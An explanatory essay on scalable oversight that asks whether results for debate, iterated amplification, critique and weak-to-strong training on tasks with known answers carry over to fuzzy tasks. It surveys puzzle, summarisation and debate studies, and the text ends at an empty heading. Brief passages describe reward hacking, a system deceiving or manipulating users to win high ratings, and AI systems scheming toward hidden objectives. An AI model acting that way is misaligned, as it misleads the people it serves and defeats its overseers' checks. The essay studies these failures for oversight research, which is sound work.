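# Do results on tasks with known answers predict how AI oversight methods work on fuzzy tasks?

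## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research concerned with supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check. Oversight methods are procedures that let a weaker overseer judge or train a more capable AI system. The overseer is the person or AI model whose judgement the method relies on. Some of the best-known methods date from 2018, and researchers have since tried them on puzzles, mathematics, code and quiz questions, nearly always with known answers. But the methods are meant for work that mostly has no known answers, such as judging a piece of research or an economic policy. Whether the results carry over to that work is a question of external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the setting where it was obtained.

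One standard way to steer a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, where no human rater could tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes how tasks become harder for people to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They can judge other tasks without being able to demonstrate them. For example, a person who could never steer a robot through a backflip can still see whether the robot has done one. On harder tasks, answers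 can have flaws too subtle for a person to notice without help.

Training on faulty ratings does more damage than the error rate alone would suggest, because the model learns to do whatever earns a high rating. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure and a fair guide to whether a product benefits people. A system that maximises it may deceive users with false appearances or manipulate them into giving high ratings.

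### Why researchers test on known answers

Scoring an oversight method means counting how often it leads to the right answer, so the experimenters must know that answer. They call it the ground truth and withhold it from the overseer. But anyone who has the right answers could train the AI system on them directly, without the oversight method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own study in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which they trained a Google DeepMind model to argue over mathematics problems before a weaker AI judge. They kept the correct answers out of the debate training and used them only for measurement and for one comparison run.

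So researchers test these methods on tasks that don't require them. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, conceded that the techniques were often "both unnecessary and cumbersome" on the systems of the day. Christiano and colleagues chose puzzles because experiments on them needed few resources and were easy to evaluate, and added that the tasks they cared about in the long run lack these advantages. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on experiments from his time at OpenAI, said that researchers must sort good outputs from bad ones without labels, so it looks impossible even to know whether they are making progress. His answer was that they do have other tasks they can supervise, and various proxies for the missing labels. This approach depends heavily on how good the proxies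 are. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question for debate is whether it transfers to domains without verifiable answers.

Researchers who withhold the known answers from a system can also still use them while developing their methods. Burns and colleagues report that they checked their results against ground truth many times during development. As a safeguard, they held back their largest model and about half of their language tasks. Even a study that never trains its final system on the answers may therefore owe some of its success to them, and a team working on a task with no known answers could not tune its methods this way.

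### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In a 2024 essay, Leike placed tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides the fuzzy end of that spectrum by how well people can supervise the work.

A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. One example from Bowkis and colleagues is deciding whether an image contains a bus. People rarely disagree about the answer, but the task is fuzzy because nobody can write down exactly what makes the answer right. Many fuzzy tasks, like this one, are easy to supervise with ordinary human ratings.

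The troublesome fuzzy tasks are the hard-to-supervise ones, on which human judgement is systematically wrong and not just noisy. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, although they lacked evidence for it. Physicists abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. In 1880, a panel of leading physicists would have confidently misgraded a paper that assumed the aether.

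The difference between noisy and systematically wrong judgments matters for testing. Suppose eleven reviewers each judge a claim correctly 70% of the time and err independently. Their majority vote is right about 92% of the time, and adding more reviewers would make it more accurate. If all eleven share a misconception, the vote repeats it, and adding more reviewers who share it does not help. An AI system trained on their verdicts will also learn the misconception.

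Measuring how often people disagree therefore reveals little about the errors they share. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from experienced AI safety researchers' preferences between research proposals. Judging proposals is clearly a fuzzy task. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. Anthropic looked for cases where people agree, because the ground truth is unclear without agreement. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it can't show whether the researchers who agree are right, and it leaves out some of the disagreement that makes the task fuzzy.

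Tasks can be hard to check for other reasons as well. The 2026 essay *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. Some tasks are only slow or expensive to check. For example, Christiano and colleagues note that a person could judge an economic policy by watching growth for several years, which is far too slow for training but does eventually give an answer. More money or time helps with such tasks, but it would have helped the physicists of 1880 only if it had led to the right experiment.

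### Four oversight methods

Debate, iterated amplification and critique are meant to improve the overseer's judgement. Weak-to-strong training leaves that judgement unchanged and relies on the stronger model to generalise beyond it.

In debate, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The overseer, called the judge, then picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange can stay short because it follows only one line through an enormous tree of possible arguments. Debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat whether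 this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer without an opponent.

In iterated amplification, a person breaks a difficult question into subquestions, passes each one to a copy of the current AI system, and combines the replies into an answer. Researchers then train the system to produce that combined answer directly, and the improved system helps with the next round of questions. The system's replies are random at first, so the person does all the work, but later the person mainly coordinates. If all goes well, the trained system approximates what a huge team of copies of the person would have answered. The method needs questions that can be split into manageable pieces, and for many fuzzy tasks critics doubt that this is possible.

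Critique is a simpler method. Researchers train a model to point out flaws in an output, and the overseer reads the criticism before judging the output. They hope that a flaw that is hard to find can still be easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, as with a bug in a program. But criticisms can also be mistaken, and an overseer may be unable to tell. Irving and colleagues use this problem to motivate debate, in which a second system answers the first system's criticisms.

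In weak-to-strong training, a small model stands in for the limited human. Burns and colleagues first fine-tune the small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples, some of them incorrectly. They then fine-tune a much larger model on those labels. The large model could learn to copy the mistakes. But it may already know how to do the task well from its earlier training, in which case the labels need only indicate which task to do, and the large model can end up more accurate than the small one. For comparison, Burns and colleagues also train the large model on correct answers.

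### Testbeds, from puzzles to real use

A testbed consists of the tasks, the models, the overseer, the source of the overseer's disadvantage and the measure of success. The source of the disadvantage matters especially because most experiments have to create it artificially. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman's 2023 slides on debate, gives the debaters "some information or skill advantage over the judge". In an information asymmetry, the experimenter hides material from the overseer that the AI system can see. Bowman's main testbed used questions about long stories. Debaters read the whole story, while judges saw only the short excerpts that debaters chose to quote. In a capability gap, the AI system is better at the task even if the overseer can see everything. To study this gap, Bowman turned to science questions that stump people from other fields even after tens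 of minutes with a search engine.

Algorithmic puzzles are at the artificial end. They are synthetic tasks, meaning tasks that a rule generates or an experimenter alters so that the answer is known by construction. In one puzzle from Christiano and colleagues, the task is to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. That study also replaced the human overseer with a hand-written program.

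Altered data is closer to real work. The experimenter takes a genuine output, such as an answer to a programming request, and plants a flaw in it. Leike calls these alterations "tampers". The altered copy is almost certainly worse than the original, so the pair has a known ranking even if nobody knows how good the original was. Leike cautions that the choice of flaws matters a lot and that natural-looking ones are hard to make.

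Benchmark questions include examination papers, competition mathematics and reading tests. People wrote most of them for other people, so their content is more natural than their format, which requires one correct answer that someone can write down. Benchmarks of longer work also tend to favor tasks with clear answers. The May 2026 essay *benchmarking real work* argues that HCAST, a set of software tasks for AI agents, contains too few fuzzy tasks, and that including more would require more capacity to judge the results.

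Sandwiching uses experts' judgements instead of an answer key. *The Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed choosing a task that a model does better than one group of people but worse than another, and then helping the less capable group to match the judgements of the more capable one. For instance, people who cannot program might try to get a coding model to write good short programs. The experts only grade the result at the end.

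Bowman and colleagues turned this into an experimental design and ran a reduced version, using an existing answer key instead of experts. Ten participants questioned an unreliable chat assistant, five about exam questions and five about stories they had five minutes to read. With its help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The researchers had to exclude one person in each group from the analysis for performing too well. On the exam questions, that person scored 84% without help, against 57% for the other four, and so could hardly serve as a weaker overseer.

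Sandwiching will not catch an error that the experts share. One reader replied to Cotra that judging success by human feedback favours things that look good to supervisors without being good. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem to watch for, but still thought that techniques that had worked in several domains, and for people of several levels of ability, had a good chance of working once models surpassed the best humans. She may be right, but this is a guess about external validity.

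Real use lies at the natural end, where tasks are naturalistic, meaning that they come from real work or real questions and contain the errors that arise there. These tasks are hard to score. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, but Leike points out that nobody wants to find out whether an agent's actions would injure someone by carrying them out. Proposed stand-ins include completed research that a model has not seen.

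### Performance gap recovered

Many studies report their results as performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure that Burns and colleagues defined for weak-to-strong training. It is the share of the distance between a floor score and a ceiling score that a method closes:

PGR = (method score − floor score) / (ceiling score − floor score)

If the floor is 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the method scores 70%, PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. PGR is 0 for a method that only matches the floor and 1 for one that reaches the ceiling.

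PGR can make a small improvement look large. In the mathematics study by Kenton and colleagues, a model trained on the verdicts of a weaker AI judge, with no opponent to criticise its solutions, peaked at 72.63% accuracy. Debate training reached 74.74%, and training on the correct answers reached 77.30%. Debate therefore recovered 2.11 points of a 4.67-point gap, which is a PGR of 45%. Because the gap is so small, small errors in the scores change PGR a lot. If debate's accuracy were 73.69%, the lower end of its 95% interval, and the other two scores stayed the same, PGR would be 23%.

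The choice of floor matters just as much. Kenton and colleagues use the accuracy reached by training without an opponent, while Burns and colleagues use the weak overseer's own accuracy, which was 66.70% in the mathematics study. With that figure as the floor, the same debate result gives a PGR of 76%. Readers therefore need to know which floor each study used before comparing their figures. The ceiling normally comes from training on correct answers, so nobody can calculate this kind of PGR for a task that has none.

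### What a testbed might predict

Someone who asks whether a result carries over to a fuzzy task may have any of four predictions in mind, and a testbed can be accurate for one but not another.

The least demanding prediction is that a method that helps on tasks with known answers will also help on fuzzy tasks, but even this can be wrong. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions than in mathematics. If so, a method that gives the judge more arguments could do harm.

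A second prediction is how much the method will help. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a far weaker model, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language benchmarks. The gains were much smaller on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, where the task is to predict which of two replies people prefer. Leike later said that anyone who had seen only the language results would have expected the method to work much better on the preference data.

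Developers choosing between methods may care more about which one is best than about exact scores, and a testbed could rank methods correctly even if all its scores were wrong. The same experiments give some reason to doubt that rankings carry over from one task to another, because the best technique differed between tasks. On a representative language task, it was an extra training term that rewards confident predictions. On chess puzzles, it was a chain of intermediate-sized models, and on the ChatGPT data, it was additional training on unlabelled text from the same source.

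Finally, a testbed might show how a method fails, which can be useful even where the scores mean little, but only if the failure can occur in the test. Burns and colleagues doubt that their testbed can produce one important failure, in which a strong model learns to imitate its overseer's mistakes. Their large models may never have learned the features needed to imitate a smaller model's errors, whereas future systems will probably represent human behaviour, including errors, very well.

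## Iterated amplification: from five algorithmic puzzles to books and arguments

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tried iterated amplification on five puzzles, and it worked almost as well as training on correct answers. Researchers have since split up tasks involving film reviews, novels and financial analysis in similar ways, but the results have been much more uneven.

The five puzzles, at their largest size, were:

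- **Permutation powering.** A fixed shuffle rearranges 64 items. Where does a given item end up after up to 63 shuffles?
- **Sequential assignments.** Each of 64 variables is either a number or the result of looking up two earlier variables in a table. What is the value of one variable?
- **Wildcard search.** A table assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits. What do the entries add up to for all strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*?
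- **Shortest path.** How many links separate two points in a network?
- **Union find.** A set of 64 points forms several separate trees, and one point in each tree has a label. Which label belongs to the tree that contains a given point?

The learner, a neural network, sees all the data for a puzzle, such as the full shuffle or the full network. The overseer doesn't see this data, but it can ask simple questions about it, such as where a single shuffle sends item 12, and it always receives the correct answer. It can also ask the learner harder subquestions. The hand-written program that stood in for a human overseer split up each puzzle's questions in one fixed way.

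### Shuffling by halves

For example, a shuffle of six items might move 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 6, 6 to 4 and 4 to 1. To find where item 1 ends up after ten shuffles, the program splits them into two sets of five. It first queries the learner for where five shuffles take 1, and the answer is 4. It then queries the learner for where five shuffles take 4, and the answer is 6, so ten shuffles take 1 to 6.

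Five is odd, so the program splits that question slightly differently. Two shuffles take 1 to 5, two more take 5 to 6, and the program looks up the last shuffle itself, which takes 6 to 4.

Early in training, the learner's replies are random, so they can't help the program answer a question about ten shuffles. But the program can work out two or three shuffles from simple lookups alone, and the learner trains on those answers until it can give them directly. The program can then use the learner's answers to handle questions about four to seven shuffles, the learner trains on those results, and the range keeps doubling until it reaches 63. The trained learner answers without splitting the question, and may use a method quite unlike halving.

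A person could not take part in every training question, so the researchers trained a second network to copy how the program chose subquestions and combined the replies. This network then helped produce the learner's training answers. The researchers needed 6,000 demonstrations from the program itself for sequential assignments and up to 24,000 for shortest path, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. These numbers count different things, since a demonstration shows how to split up a question and an example gives its final answer. Still, a team of people could plausibly provide 24,000 demonstrations but not tens of millions of answers.

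Compared with training on correct answers, amplification learned all five puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown and used about twice as much computation per question. Christiano and colleagues had not expected it to keep pace, so this was a good result.

### What the puzzles provide for free

In each puzzle, the researchers already knew an exact way to split every question. Each subquestion has a single right answer that doesn't depend on the larger question. For example, five shuffles take 1 to 4 regardless of what that answer is used for. If the answers to the subquestions are right, the combined answer is certain to be right. The program can also catch some mistakes. In the shortest path puzzle, it checks whether the learner's proposed next point is linked to the starting point.

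The training questions were also easy to choose. The learner has to practise on every subquestion that might come up, and when the subquestions come from halving the number of shuffles, this only means including questions with fewer shuffles. On a more realistic task, the designers would have to work out a suitable range of questions.

Christiano and colleagues said that their experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". They were still optimistic, mainly because organisations often outperform individuals. Their example is comparing two designs for a public transport system. Some copies of the AI could estimate costs from similar projects, others could forecast how many people would use each design, and a person would weigh up the findings. Even an inefficient split is enough if it makes the answer slightly better than one copy's answer,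 because training can build on the improvement.

The argument is reasonable, but the person in the example has to make decisions such as how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones. None of the five puzzles contains a step like that.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested decomposition on natural text, with people in every role. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge then saw a single step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

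Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the procedure classified 69% of 49 claims correctly, compared with 51% if it had rejected every claim. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

Even this modest result probably overstates how well the method worked. Ought chose the pass mark and the rule for combining judges' estimates after seeing the data, and other reasonable choices gave 59% or 55%. Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, and were told to pick claims that suited a two-level argument. Arguments with only one level scored 65%, which is too close to 69% to show that the second level helped.

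One of the false claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", so a judge who saw only these could reasonably agree. But the reviewer meant immature adults. Other parts of the review make this clear by, for example, calling one of the characters a college graduate. Unlike the result of five shuffles, the meaning of "kids" depends on the rest of the text, and the clues there were hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

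Ought hoped that larger arguments would do better, since the evidence for some true claims was too indirect to fit in a small one. But if every step must pass, longer arguments for true claims are more likely to be rejected. Suppose judges wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time, independently. They would then accept a true claim with four sound steps 66% of the time, and one with twenty only 12% of the time. Larger arguments may also be too long for anyone to check.

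### Summarising novels

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, used decomposition to train GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary remained.

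People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two. Reading a book took them more than 12 hours on average, and summarising it took another hour or more. A single step of the divided task was more than 50 times quicker, which made the project practical.

The researchers paid two people to read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries of them. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes received the same scores, but on average they were significantly better than the model's. Ratings for whole books were also lower than those for any individual step.

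The steps could look better than the whole because labellers compared each summary only with its source text, which above the lowest level was a set of earlier summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model's excerpt didn't include enough of the chapter to make this clear, and the model wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller at the next level would see only the mention of marriage, and would have to mark the new summary accurate if it repeated the mistake.

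Other information disappears even when no one makes a mistake. If a novel shows resentment building through many small details, each detail may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, and the final summary will then miss a major theme. Wu and colleagues concluded that decomposition could be "fundamentally limiting" for some tasks, but left open which ones.

Training on the higher levels also gave disappointing results. A model trained on only the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on all levels, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before. The researchers could not explain the drop. Training on higher levels may have been difficult partly because labellers agreed less with one another when the summaries they saw were incoherent. In the shuffling puzzle, by contrast, all the progress came from training on larger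 and larger questions.

The study shows that decomposition can make human supervision of a long task affordable, but not that it gives better summaries than training on whole books, which would have cost too much to try. Some of the errors also reflect a limit of the technology in 2021, because GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time and so could not go back to the book.

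Later models can read far more text at once, but splitting the text can still help them. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as GPT-4o on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. On a retrieval task, accuracy fell rapidly once the input exceeded tens of thousands of tokens. Weaker models that each read one piece often beat a stronger model that read the whole input, unless the answer depended heavily on connections between pieces.

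Xu and colleagues express the share of the ideal score that a divided system keeps as a product:

share kept = task factor × combination factor × model factor

The model factor falls when workers make mistakes on their own pieces, and the combination factor falls when the system merges good partial answers badly. The task factor measures how much is lost by splitting the task, even if everything else works perfectly. If all three factors are 0.9, the system keeps 73% of the ideal score.

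A good split can sometimes avoid the loss. Suppose one worker has the numbers 4, 9 and 11, another has 6, 7 and 12, and the question asks for the second-smallest number overall. If each worker reports its own second-smallest number, the manager receives 9 and 7 and cannot recover the right answer, 6. If each reports its two smallest numbers, the manager can. Knowing in advance which details of a novel will matter is much harder.

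### Newer puzzles, and why some tasks split badly

A striking recent success for decomposition is on another puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks one at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed it without a wrong move using GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model.

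They gave the model a correct strategy and asked it for one move at a time, showing it only the previous move and the current position. They sampled answers for each move until one answer led every other by three votes, and threw away any response that was too long or badly formatted. If a single answer is right with probability p, errors are independent, and there is only one wrong alternative, a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

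1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong. Without voting, it has practically no chance of finishing the game. If a move needs a three-vote lead to be chosen, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the model finishes the game about 99.9% of the time.

This works only if wrong answers don't keep recurring on the same move. They rarely did here. In two separate runs over 10,000 sampled positions, the model never made a mistake on the same position twice. Meyerson and colleagues note that they tested execution, not insight, because they supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. They don't know which tasks will be hard to split up this way.

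Voting on one move at a time can fail even on another puzzle with a known strategy. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places. With voting, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of games with 11 pieces on each side, 16% with 12 and none with 13, although a game with 13 needs only 195 moves. The model was nearly always right on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and adding votes only reinforces such errors. When Pushkin and Abbé had the model plan eight moves ahead wherever its answers disagreed, it solved 76% of the games with 13. This small amount of extra context largely made up for splitting the task into single moves. They left out the step that discards suspicious responses, and doubt that it would catch errors the model makes confidently.

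Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping are about equally artificial, so artificiality alone cannot explain why splitting works on one and fails on the other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on longer tasks when it compared single AI agents with teams under the same computing budget. On financial analysis, where agents can look into different parts separately, a team with a central coordinator performed 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning game, which is more artificial and harder to split because each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse.

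Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model from features of the tasks and teams. The model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. So on these benchmarks, the best arrangement was easier to predict than how well it would perform.

A change of task can have an even larger effect. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) introduced a method in which a model calls copies of itself on pieces of a long input. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a replication study, reports that the original experiments found significant gains on a difficult long-text benchmark. But when *DAR* (2026) tested a version on tasks that involve applying written rules, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 12.5% on one of them, called Airline. On a set of yes/no questions, it fell only from 70.0% to 68.3%. So success with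 decomposition doesn't carry over reliably even between tasks with known answers.

### Judgement and correlated evidence

Bowkis and colleagues raise two objections to using decomposition on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. They have in mind AI agents that do safety research and then estimate how likely the next AI system is to be scheming, meaning it pursues a hidden objective.

They argue first that some subtasks will still need judgement. One subquestion might be how much we can learn about a new system from an experiment on a deliberately flawed model. Experts could disagree about this, and splitting the question further may only produce more questions like it. Existing methods assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. Ought's results give some reason to doubt this even for film reviews. Judges' estimates for the same step varied widely, and in an analysis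 of nine false claims that the procedure had accepted, eight were accepted partly because steps were too complex.

The other objection is that combining the answers can produce far too much confidence even when each answer is sound. Suppose an assessment rests on ten findings, each twice as likely to turn up if the new system is safe as if it is not. Each finding doubles the odds that the system is safe. If the findings are independent, they multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, which raises the probability that the system is safe from 50% to 99.9%. But if all ten rest on one shared fact, they count as a single finding and only double the odds, so the probability is 67%.

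Real evidence will usually lie between these extremes, and somebody has to judge how much the findings overlap. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. A reviewer might notice that, but other connections are harder to find. Checking the findings two at a time can also miss a connection. For example, if two people each toss a fair coin and a third records whether the coins match, any two of these three results are independent, yet any two determine the third.

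None of the experiments above had to solve this problem. Halving combines answers that are either right or wrong, Ought rejected a claim if any step failed, and the book model summarised whatever summaries it received. The voting in Checkers Jumping failed for a related reason. It treated repeated answers as independent evidence when they shared the same error.

Defenders of decomposition can reply that it doesn't need to remove all judgement. Bowkis and colleagues themselves accept that it is still useful if each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole, though they don't know how often this holds in safety research. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also treats it as an open question which tasks can be usefully split.

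This answers the objection about judgement well, but the one about correlated evidence much less well. Easier subtasks help only if the method can also combine the answers. Wu and colleagues' labellers had small, manageable steps to judge, but the whole-book summaries were still worse than the steps.

Researchers could test this on tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring how well AI agents predict sets of correlated events, and giving non-experts problems with complicated correlations that experts can check. Such tests would include a difficulty that the 2018 puzzles left out.

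## Debate: from hidden pixels and hidden passages to problems the judge can see

Iterated amplification needs someone to split a question into parts before anyone answers it. In debate, the debaters choose which part to examine and can go straight to the point they disagree on. In the first experiments, the debaters had an advantage because they had information the judge lacked, which Irving and colleagues described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

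An information asymmetry, where the judge lacks facts, needs a different remedy from a capability gap, where the judge has all the facts but can't see what follows from them. A method that is good at supplying facts may not help the judge reason. The experiments below started with hidden facts and only later turned to problems that the judge can see in full. None of them trained the debaters on the task, although other researchers have since done so with reinforcement learning.

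### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The 2018 experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, which was hidden from the judge. One debater claimed the correct digit and the other claimed a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, up to six in total, or four in a harder version. They could choose pixels that would mislead the judge, but they couldn't lie about what a pixel contained. The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. A debater won if the judge rated their digit as more likely than their opponent's.

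With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

Much of this gain came from a rule that made the liar name a digit at the start and stick to it. When Irving and colleagues instead let the liar win if the judge picked any wrong digit, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

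Most of the lies that succeeded under the stricter rule were of a few types, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't show the judge the empty space where the extra stroke of an 8 would have been.

The debaters were also unusually strong. A search program chose their moves by trying 10,000 continuations before each one and scoring them with the judge itself, so the debaters could predict exactly how the judge would react. Irving and colleagues did not claim that such results would carry over to everything. They proposed a similar game for people, using photographs of cats and dogs, and acknowledged that someone could believe debate works for that game and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

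### Stories the judge could skim

The next experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), paid writers read the stories and wrote a short argument, with up to three quotations, for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers and could consult the whole story. Depending on the question, they were also given the quotations, both the quotations and the arguments, or nothing more.

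Workers did better with the quotations, but adding arguments brought no further improvement. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these questions, workers scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. In a later survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had come to ignore the arguments, often because they found them misleading.

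One possible reason is that the writers never replied to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore had professional writers add counter-arguments. They also picked better judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with quotations alone, 72.8% after reading the arguments, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments as well. These differences are too small to show that debate did harm, but it clearly didn't help much.

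### Stories the judge could not see

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used questions from the same collection but hid the story from the judge entirely. Most of the participants were on New York University's competitive debate team. The debaters could show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, where a single person argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the cases.

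When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges chose the right answer 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, improved GPT-4-Turbo's debating by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. With a model as the judge, accuracy was 48% without help, 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate. A model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed a little over 60% of the gap between the unaided judge's score and that one. Human judges scored 60% without help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate.

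### Did the judges need arguments or only quotations?

Several differences between the studies could explain why these results seem to reverse the earlier ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists three to which Michael and colleagues attributed their success: their debates were longer, their judges could ask questions, and the story was completely hidden. Khan and colleagues later found that human judges did equally well with and without asking questions, which is evidence against the second explanation. The hidden story is probably the most important difference, though the debaters' skill may also have mattered.

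If so, the gains may come mainly from evidence retrieval. A judge who can't see the story will do better with almost any relevant passage from it, and debate supplies such passages. Parrish and colleagues measured what arguments added to quotations, so they could separate the two effects. In the main comparisons by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues, judges always received the quotations and arguments together.

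But getting more quotations isn't enough. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges did worse with consultants than with debaters, even though consultants showed them more of the story (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5%). In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, an opponent would have had every reason to quote that evidence. Debate helped these judges by bringing them evidence from both sides, but that may do nothing for a judge who already has the evidence.

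### Nine tasks, some with nothing hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. On three tasks, the debaters could quote from an article the judge didn't see. On the other six, which ranged from mathematics and logic to questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. One set of very difficult science questions appeared in both groups. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

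When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than without help. But every judge did best when it could read the article. Even a weak model did better with the whole text than with the parts that stronger models had picked out for it.

Most of the benefit disappeared on the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with a debate than on its own, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, since Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters.

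This strongly supports the retrieval explanation, but Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges were bad at judging debates, because developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, Julian Michael called the lack of positive results on these tasks a little disappointing and said that models were not yet very good at debating or judging. If that was the problem, better models might benefit from debate even when nothing is hidden from the judge.

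### When there is too much to read

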